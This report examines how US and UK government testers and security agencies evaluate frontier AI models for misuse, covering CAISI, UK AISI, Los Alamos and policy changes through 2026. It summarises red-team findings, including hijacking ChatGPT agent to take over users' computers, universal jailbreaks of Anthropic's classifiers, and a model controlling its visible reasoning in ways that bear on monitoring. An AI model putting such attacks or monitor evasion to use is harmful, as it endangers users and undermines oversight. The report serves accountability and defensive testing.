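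The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using for someone and impersonate that person on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fixes made the product safer for its users, but the findings provide little evidence of how much the model would help a user attack somebody else.

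Government testers had a larger effect on Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching it. The institutes also built an automated system that turns weak attacks into stronger ones.

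As far as the companies have disclosed, none of this required secret knowledge about terrorists or hackers. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that government testers tried to make ChatGPT agent answer. The testers contributed their skill at attacking AI systems, and unusually deep access helped them. Anthropic, for example, let them see its classifiers' scores, so they could tell which version of an attack had come closest to succeeding.

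### OpenAI's experiment with Los Alamos

The trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory is the best-documented case of a US weapons laboratory testing how much an AI model helps with biology. OpenAI (2024) announced it in July 2024 as the first test in a physical laboratory of frontier models that handle sound and images. The company's earlier biological tests relied on written answers, but someone who can describe a procedure may still fail to carry it out.

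Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues reported the results 17 months later in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). By then the experiment had become much narrower.

| | Planned in July 2024 | Reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, with voice and vision | ChatGPT o1, with text prompts |
| Participants | Experts and novices | Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this work |
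| Task | Standard tasks, which might include altering, growing and separating cells | Making *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin |
| Measure | How often and how accurately people completed tasks | Whether people completed each of three days' work, and whether the product was there |

The researchers dropped the voice and video version after volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. It also gave poor advice about equipment, often telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve that problem, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

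In the final version, five people had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the ChatGPT group completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the internet-only group. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users would still have had at least this large a lead by chance about 26% of the time. The study would have needed roughly 23 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 20% and 60%.

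After participants who had failed tried again, the gap narrowed to four finishers in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group. (The paper's text gives the internet group one extra success on the second attempt, but its table shows two, which fits the total.) The laboratory could not detect proinsulin in the sample from one finisher in each group. Excluding those two, three people succeeded with ChatGPT and two without it, a lead that chance alone would produce half the time.

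Experts also helped participants who got stuck, because the researchers wanted to see every stage of the task. A malicious novice would have no such adviser, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people could finish it without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results "consistent with" uplift in practical skill and say that future studies need more participants. Five months earlier, in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory had been less cautious, saying that the findings showed ways in which AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious purposes.

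The trouble with equipment may be the most useful finding for a developer. If novices depend on a model to explain unfamiliar machines, the developer could have the model refuse to give detailed operating instructions in suspicious conversations. The researchers suggested a safeguard of this kind, but it is not clear whether OpenAI acted on the suggestion. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions the work with Los Alamos in half a sentence. The ChatGPT agent system card, published two weeks after the laboratory's summary, does not list the trial among its biological and chemical evaluations.

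The published method did not depend on classified knowledge. The procedure is common in biological research, and the researchers assumed a lone or mostly isolated actor, a type that developers already describe from public sources. Los Alamos funded the research itself, and OpenAI provided the models and technical advice. The laboratory could have used secret records of past weapons programmes to choose a task with the same difficult steps as the real one, but the paper does not mention doing so.

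Other researchers have since run a trial that was about 15 times as large as the one at Los Alamos and covered a longer process. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together the tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists make a virus from its genetic code. One group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet. Neither group had human guidance.

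OpenAI's partnership with Los Alamos has continued, but its known work has moved towards ordinary science. By April 2026 the partners were using AI to design proteins and catalysts, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI also promises to work with national laboratories and defence-science organisations on resilience to biological threats. That work could improve a country's defences without changing how OpenAI assesses misuse of its own models.

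### Testers inside the British government

In Britain, a government institute, UK AISI, tests developers' models and also works closely with the security agencies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and with unnamed "defence science agencies" to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. The institute's findings inform its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

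Security agencies clearly learn about models through this arrangement, but it is much less clear how much developers learn about threats. The UK government factsheet doesn't mention classified information or whether intelligence influences the choice of tests. A UK AISI tester could presumably ask someone at the NCSC whether an attack scenario is realistic, but officials have not said how often this happens or whether it has ever changed a test.

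UK AISI shares its findings with developers quickly and directly. OpenAI met UK AISI's testers about once a week in the months before releasing GPT-5, and built special versions of its systems in response to their findings. Anthropic spoke to government testers daily at critical times. This contact lets an engineer ask a tester why an attack worked and try a fix the same week.

Some findings also appear in the developer's own publications. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI studied whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra controlled the content of its reasoning far better than its predecessor, following instructions about it in 93% of samples compared with 48%. UK AISI also said that it could not complete tests in which the model uses tools to carry out tasks, and that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.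 These findings are useful independent evidence about the model, but again they do not cover who might misuse it.

The United States divides this work among separate agencies, so a specialist's advice may pass through the TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI before it reaches a developer. In Britain, the same person may talk to both the intelligence specialist and the company's engineers.

A British tester is still bound by secrecy, even though she works inside government. Like a company's cleared employee, she can't tell a secret to an engineer who lacks a clearance, and she might reveal it just by showing unexpected interest in one step. A CAISI scientist who has never seen the secret can discuss every step freely. The British design probably makes it easier for secret knowledge to influence a test, but not easier for testers to explain that influence to the developer.

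The published results don't show which design works better. UK AISI appears more often than CAISI in the record of flaws, including in the mid-2026 system cards that Transformer compared. But OpenAI gave UK AISI extra access in 2025, including to its policy text and its monitors' reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find. The difference may be due to that access, or to the number and skill of the testers, as much as to how each government organises its work.

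### What would show that a secret changed an assessment?

The clearest evidence that classified information made a difference would be a developer's threat model from before and after a government briefing. Both times, the developer would write down which step it thought was hardest, which tests it planned and how dangerous it judged its AI model to be. The comparison would need to show that officials persuaded the developer that another step was harder, and that a new test of that step changed its judgement of the danger.

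Suppose a developer can ask its model 100 test questions and flags the model if it answers more than half correctly. The model gets 20% right on growing a biological agent and 75% right on spreading it (these numbers are invented). The developer thinks growing is harder, so it writes 80 questions about growing and 20 about spreading, and the model passes with a score of 31%. Officials then explain that most past attempts failed at spreading the agent. The developer reverses the proportions, and the same model now fails because it scores 64%.

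Even this would not prove that the knowledge had to come from a government. A retired weapons scientist or a good literature search might have led to the same correction. A fair comparison would start two teams with the same threat model, give one a briefing from cleared officials and the other access to the best outside experts, and compare their revisions. The added value of the officials' briefing would be the correct changes that only the first team made.

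Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of working with the two institutes describes a change of this kind. Anthropic comes closest, saying the institutes helped identify "areas where additional evidence may be needed to support our threat models". This probably means officials questioned how well the company had supported its assumptions, which a good outside reviewer could do without classified information. Anthropic does not say which assumptions they questioned or whether it changed any.

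In August 2025, Anthropic described its nuclear partnership as a model for other national security fields. NNSA's list of warning signs is the best public example of a government sharing threat knowledge in a form a developer can use. There is no equivalent list for biology, chemistry or hacking in the September 2025 statements.

The lack of public evidence is a weaker sign than it seems that governments have contributed little, because companies tell governments more than they tell the public. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national institutes and other chosen organisations. Secrecy rules might also prevent a company from publishing how it redistributed its test questions after a briefing. But a company could safely say that a briefing had changed its threat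 model without saying how.

### What outside experts supplied instead

Experts led OpenAI to expand its threat model for ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI does not credit this to a government. Its threshold for biological risk concerned novices who might make known biological threats. While OpenAI was developing the threat model, experts identified a further danger, that the agent could directly help people who already had expertise. OpenAI added this to the threat model and took measures against it before release. The only organisation it names among the outside experts is SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, though the others may have included government officials.

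OpenAI has continued to rely on such experts. While preparing for models more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. OpenAI says the workshop helped it define the main bottlenecks, choose tests for them and extend its list of possible safeguards. Developers hope to get roughly the same help from classified briefings.

Contractors also wrote many of the tests. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific because of its experience with dangerous biological agents "in a national security setting". Some of the resulting questions cover practical knowledge that people normally get only by doing the work or asking someone who has. Specialists at Signature Science, another firm with national security experience, assessed whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

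These firms complicate any comparison between government and private knowledge. An employee who once worked on a government programme can't reveal its secrets but still has a sense of which steps usually go wrong. Some of what governments learned may therefore have reached developers through contractors, without an official briefing.

Unclassified tests can also have answers that are absent from a model's training data. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three biological tests that used unpublished results from scientific collaborators. The company could check the model's predictions against real experiments and publish the scores, which would be difficult with data from a secret weapons programme.

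To test Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. These tests gave OpenAI direct evidence of a dangerous ability, and it did not need an intelligence agency to supply the flaws.

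Irregular, a private security company, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved real systems. Astra solved 86 but none of the hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Governments run similar tests. A British evaluation placed GPT-5.5 among the strongest models at cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both kinds of test measure what a model can do and require no information about a particular attacker.

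Outside organisations also look for flaws in safeguards. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, while UK AISI found seven universal attacks. UK AISI had deeper access and several rounds of testing, and started with earlier versions of the safeguards, so these results don't show that its testers were better. Four private companies later tried to break Astra's safeguards and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

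Outside experts find it harder to answer questions about what real attackers do. In its threat model for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI calls a step critical if a weapon requires it, AI could play a central part in it, and it is common to several types of actor, from states to lone attackers. Scientists can judge the first two criteria from their own knowledge, but they have few public cases to help them judge the third. Governments may have decades of records on state programmes and failed plots. OpenAI also assumes that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and designed its monitoring and bans around that assumption. An intelligence service that had watched a real group use AI could tell the company whether the assumption was right.

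## Did the arrangements survive changes in US policy?

President Trump has cancelled the two presidential directives behind much of the US testing. He revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's general order on AI, on his first day in office in January 2025, and replaced the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. Testing continued, mostly under voluntary agreements that neither decision ended. But the arrangements could survive in name even if officials stopped telling developers about threats, which is the function that matters most here and leaves few public traces.

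### Changes in 2025

CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived two orders reversing earlier AI policy. The first repealed Executive Order 14110, which had asked developers to evaluate their models' safety and report on models with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The repeal reduced what the government asked companies to disclose, but isn't known to have stopped officials from telling companies about threats. In the second order, three days later, Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

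NNSA also kept working with Anthropic. In August 2025, seven months after the repeal, Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* and said NNSA was still helping it evaluate models. The two had started working on safeguards after about a year of tests that began in April 2024, so NNSA probably wrote its list of warning signs after Trump took office. If so, the clearest known case of a US agency sharing threat knowledge with a developer came after the repeal.

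On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The tasks he gave it were less of a change. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and close work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The October 2024 memorandum had already given the institute much the same testing role.

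CAISI also had to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and study how adversaries used them. That work could give American developers some threat knowledge, for example if CAISI learned how hackers were using a Chinese model. But it took staff time away from testing American models.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which treated AI as a race with China and called for fewer regulatory barriers. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan still gave CAISI the lead role in national security assessments of AI models. So CAISI had a mandate from the new administration, but not from Congress.

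CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the plan. Tom's Hardware reports this reason but not which terms changed. There is no public evidence that the new terms weakened the feedback that CAISI planned in 2024 to give both companies. If they did, CAISI could test as many models as before while the companies learned less.

### The replacement of the October 2024 memorandum

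The October 2024 memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's presidency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it, along with "associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) dates the signing of NSPM-11 to 5 June 2026, while Klare dates it to 6 June.

The new memorandum is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Its public text leaves out most of the old instructions on testing models for misuse.

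| Subject | October 2024 memorandum | NSPM-11, public text |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Leads voluntary, unclassified tests and is the main channel for warning developers of significant harm | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear risk | The Energy Department tests frontier models | Not mentioned |
| Chemical and biological risk | Agencies plan classified tests and set up a pilot project | Not mentioned |
| NSA testing | Rapid classified tests of hacking ability | Standard methods for testing AI in national security |
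| Sharing results | Agencies send test results to CAISI within 30 days, if secrecy rules allow | Not mentioned |
| Threat knowledge for developers | General guidance from CAISI on testing for misuse | Partnerships that "may include sharing threat intelligence" |

The White House also did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI. It planned a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, which could contain instructions on weapons testing that the public text lacks.

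Agencies don't need a presidential instruction to do work the law already permits, and the White House states that the memorandum does not limit their legal authority. NNSA can therefore still test a willing company's model. The loss of rules on sharing results may matter more. If the NSA finds that a model is alarmingly good at a harmful task, the public directives no longer require it to tell CAISI, and they no longer name CAISI as the main channel for warning the developer.

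The clause on partnerships seems to benefit developers. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until about 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies. Besides threat intelligence, the partnerships could include joint red-teaming, help vetting staff, and security research that companies can't do alone. It is not publicly known whether the agencies met the deadline.

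However, the partnerships are meant to protect the companies' own technology. They cover distillation attacks, for example, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A briefing on which foreign hackers are targeting AI companies could lead a developer to guard its models better. It might also change the assumption in the developer's threat model about how likely a hostile state is to obtain a copy without safeguards. But the developer would not learn from it which step in making a pathogen people usually fail at.

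The change leaves the TRAINS Taskforce without the directive it was set up to implement. In May 2026, a month before the change, NIST said that experts regularly commented through the taskforce. Nothing made public since then shows whether they still do. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, ExecutiveGov reported. All three had belonged to TRAINS from the start, so some of its members were still working together. But the practices cover AI agents that break their operators' rules, not people who misuse a model, and ExecutiveGov's report does not mention TRAINS.

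### Who leads the testing?

In early May 2026, CAISI was signing its new testing agreements with developers. At the same time, according to Axios, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was drafting a framework that would have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The same developer could have faced testers from both CAISI and the Pentagon, with different questions and no obligation to compare results.

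In June, Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of the secret hacking threshold. CAISI kept its voluntary testing of hacking, biological and chemical risks, but no public directive now puts any agency in charge of classified tests for biological or chemical misuse.

This division could leave a developer with findings it can't reconcile. Suppose the NSA rules that a model is covered, but CAISI's unclassified tests show it is only slightly better at hacking than its predecessor. The NSA may have used harder tasks, or it may know that the small improvement came at a step where real attackers get stuck. The developer would respond differently in each case. Under the old memorandum, CAISI would at least have been the natural place to ask which explanation was right.

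CISA lost influence during the same period. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, reports that the administration spent a year cutting the agency's capacity and gave the National Cyber Director a greater role in policy. Anthropic had briefed CISA on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had withheld it from the public, but CISA did not have access to the model. The NSA was using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

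### A new name and a new task force

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump's order in late September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence". The order gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so the new name alone did not change the centre's work.

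The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced soon afterwards, could matter more. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, so he is well placed to bring their knowledge into those recommendations. But the force is temporary, and its announced tasks don't include briefing developers on threats.

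At about the same time, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money. It might also get more help from intelligence agencies, which have little reason to prioritise a small Commerce Department office. Because the arrangement is informal, a developer may not be able to tell who decided what CAISI could pass on.

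CISA has been missing from public discussion of the AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. But the agency had helped write the October practices, so it had not stopped working on AI.

### CAISI's money and directors

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads (an invented but plausible figure), CAISI's whole budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave nothing for computing. They would have to cover five American companies, several kinds of misuse and the growing list of Chinese models.

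CAISI depends on experts employed by other agencies, and TRAINS was the way to bring them in. A well-funded centre could hire its own weapons specialists and apply for their clearances. CAISI probably can't hire many, so it would lose more than UK AISI would if other agencies stopped lending staff.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, took the job in April 2026 and lost it after four days. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take it, but White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director.

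Technical staff can test a model without a permanent director, but someone senior has to persuade the NSA or NNSA to share knowledge it would rather keep to itself. An acting director who also runs another agency has less time for that. In May, the centre also had no permanent basis in law. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but Congress had not passed any.

### The dispute with Anthropic

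The government's dispute with Anthropic strained several of these arrangements at once. In February 2026, contract talks with the Pentagon broke down because Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using the company's products in government work.

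Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. That designation remains in force despite the California ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

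The designation applies to what the government and its contractors buy and use, and does not forbid Anthropic from giving officials a model to test. The distinction is less clear in practice, because testing a model involves using it, and private contractors operate most of the national laboratories. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* reported that when the dispute began, federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. A cautious laboratory lawyer might have stopped the tests along with all other uses of the model.

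Other parts of the government soon worked around the ban. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview. In May, CAISI announced its renegotiated agreement with Anthropic while the company was suing the government. Many agencies were still using Claude in some form in September, according to Klare.

The NSA's access suffered more from the June export controls on Anthropic's models than from the supply-chain designation. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the controls, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The designation did not cause that loss, and the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

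The NSA's red teams had apparently used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's networks. An American official reportedly told a journalist at The Economist that the teams' authority to do so came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. If that is right, an intelligence agency's ability to study a dangerous model depended on a company's programme, and an export order from the agency's own government could end it. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, but it is unclear whether the NSA's teams regained access.

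The known contacts that survived the dispute mostly let the government learn about Anthropic's models. Officials had a strong reason to continue them, because Mythos could find flaws in government systems. They had less immediate reason to keep telling Anthropic about threats, although the public might benefit just as much from that.

### Did NNSA keep testing Claude?

Public sources do not establish whether NNSA continued testing Claude after February 2026. Anthropic described the partnership as current in its February system card for Opus 4.6. After Trump's order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Salem. The department does not appear to have announced the outcome of that review. Anthropic's later system cards have no nuclear section, but this does not prove that testing stopped.

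The June memorandum allowed exceptions under which the work could continue. It directed agencies that run national security systems to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, but agencies could grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as testing and threat-intelligence sharing. An agency head who grants one must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days but does not have to announce it. NNSA could therefore have tested Claude throughout the dispute without any public sign.

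The classifier depends less on the partnership. Anthropic runs it on its own service and already has NNSA's list, so it could keep flagging conversations if the partnership ended. But without NNSA, Anthropic couldn't learn of new warning signs or have the agency check an updated version. The classifier could stay in use for years while the knowledge behind it went out of date.

### Status in December 2026

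The table separates arrangements that still have a known function from those where only the name or the last announcement remains. "Unknown" means there is no clear public evidence either way.

| Arrangement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | In force, changed | CAISI announced renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and three new ones in May 2026. The new terms on feedback are unknown. |
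| CAISI as an institution | In force, changed | It has had two new names. It still issues guidance, but has an acting director and informal ties to the White House. |
| October 2024 memorandum's testing rules | Lapsed | The White House rescinded them in June 2026. The classified annex to the new memorandum may replace some of them. |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Unknown | NIST described it as active in May 2026. The directive behind it lapsed in June, and later joint work by three members does not mention it. |
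| NNSA's testing of Claude | Unknown | Anthropic described it as current in February 2026. The Energy Department was reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology in March. |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Unknown, probably in force | Anthropic deployed it by August 2025 and can run it without NNSA. |
| NSA's classified hacking tests | In force, changed | Executive Order 14409 gave them a new basis in June 2026, and officials said the framework was ready in August. No company has publicly confirmed a verdict. |
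| Classified chemical and biological tests | Unknown | The October 2024 memorandum ordered a pilot project. No agency is known to have announced one, and the instruction has lapsed. |
| Threat-intelligence partnerships under NSPM-11 | Unknown | They were due by about 3 October 2026. |
| OpenAI's work with Los Alamos | In force, changed | The biology trial ended. By April 2026 the partners were designing proteins and catalysts. |
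| UK AISI's testing of American models | In force | OpenAI published some of the institute's findings in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. |

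## Who can check an assessment that rests on secrets?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources in the article identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies, but people outside the government would no longer see the results.

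The stated reason for the halt was that agencies were still carrying out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Some also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal's sources also said that CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared in May because White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished the order.

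### Has publication resumed?

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the first known objection from Congress. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing but wanted CAISI to work alongside it. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

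Five Democratic senators followed in August with a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) asking what standards officials used to restrict a model, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could rebut a finding. Ten days later, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking him to justify the halt. No reply to either letter appears to be public.

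By then CAISI had already published two more assessments, both of models from Chinese companies. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026), a Z.ai model, appeared on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Moonshot AI model, followed six days later. Either the halt had never covered Chinese models or officials had relaxed it within six weeks.

By December 2026, CAISI had only partly resumed publication. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad for the period since June, but it does seem to be true of American models. CAISI isn't known to have published an assessment of one since the halt, and the Kimi K3 report includes them only as an unnamed comparison group. The centre has also issued guidance, including the October practices for handling incidents.

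The framework for the NSA's hacking tests has also stayed secret, and in October two Democratic senators asked how much the AI industry had influenced it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

### What secrecy protects

A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model to answer them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its developer then trains it on the answers to the 50 that are public. If it now scores 48 on the public half and 21 on the hidden half, its real ability has barely changed. An agency with no hidden questions would see only the large improvement.

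Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, held back the data for its chemistry benchmark DualChem because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to its head of policy, Max Fenkell, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The company developed the 600 questions with CAISI and published the benchmark in October.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 gives this argument some support. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private testing put it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The gap may have arisen because DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, but the two sides could also have used different tasks or settings. CAISI still published its conclusions, which shows that an agency can release scores while keeping its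 questions secret.

The other argument for secrecy is that results can guide attackers. A criminal who reads that one model readily helps with hacking learns which model to use. CAISI's reports before June 2026 described weaknesses in Chinese models, but this gave attackers little because anyone could download those models and find the weaknesses by trying them. As CAISI notes of GLM-5.2, people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

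Publishing details of a weakness could help attackers much more if the model were available only through the company's own service and the company hadn't yet fixed the weakness. Even then, delaying publication may be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that government testers had found in their safeguards, but only after responding to those flaws.

CAISI's earlier reports are a poor guide to the hardest case, in which the choice of questions reflects classified knowledge and publishing scores for each skill would reveal that knowledge. Governments have good reason to keep those scores secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of models the NSA has tested or how long each test took.

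### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't correct errors in an assessment they can't see. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI concluded that Chinese models were falling further behind American ones. The Decoder compared this with an independent index from Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed fairly steady. The two measures used different tests, so CAISI was not necessarily wrong. But if the report had been secret, officials might have based policy towards China on it without learning of the conflicting data. Publication didn't settle the dispute, because outsiders couldn't rerun CAISI's private tests.

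CAISI's draft guidance for other testers on benchmarks focuses on transparency, validity and reproducibility, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). It recommends that testers document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. The NSA could do this in a classified file, but an outside scientist still couldn't reproduce its work.

The Kimi K3 report shows how much a reader can check when testers publish their numbers. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 0.3% and 45%. UK AISI and CAISI also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that they had estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. A company that received only a "covered" or "not covered" verdict would not have any of this information.

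Publication can also show what testers couldn't check. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew they were relying on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

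The claim that the halt kept other developers from learning is less convincing. CAISI had never published most of its evaluations, so even before June a developer usually couldn't find out what testers had found in a rival's unreleased model. Guidance on how to run tests was probably more useful to developers, and CAISI kept issuing it.

Politics can distort published findings as well as secret ones. CAISI's public focus on the weaknesses of Chinese models suited an administration that described AI as a race with China, but readers could at least see that choice. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish "as appropriate". He could identify the omission because the reports were public. If an official removes a section from a classified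 report, only a few cleared readers can notice, and they may work for the same official.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

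Lutnick used export-control powers over technologies essential to national security. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says the reason was a perceived flaw in the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit. The warning apparently came from another company. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute, reports that this company had alerted the Commerce Department to a possible loophole in the limits on using the models to find software vulnerabilities. There is no public evidence that classified intelligence prompted the order. The NSA's new tests can't have prompted it, since Trump had ordered their creation only ten days before.

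Anthropic disagreed with officials about the flaw, probably over how serious it was. It is unclear how much evidence the company saw. The five senators wrote that the order cited "an undisclosed national security concern", which was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, works on only a limited range of forbidden requests. If officials gave Anthropic only a general description, its engineers would have had to guess which weakness to fix. The ban on foreign employees may also have excluded some of the people best able to reproduce the jailbreak.

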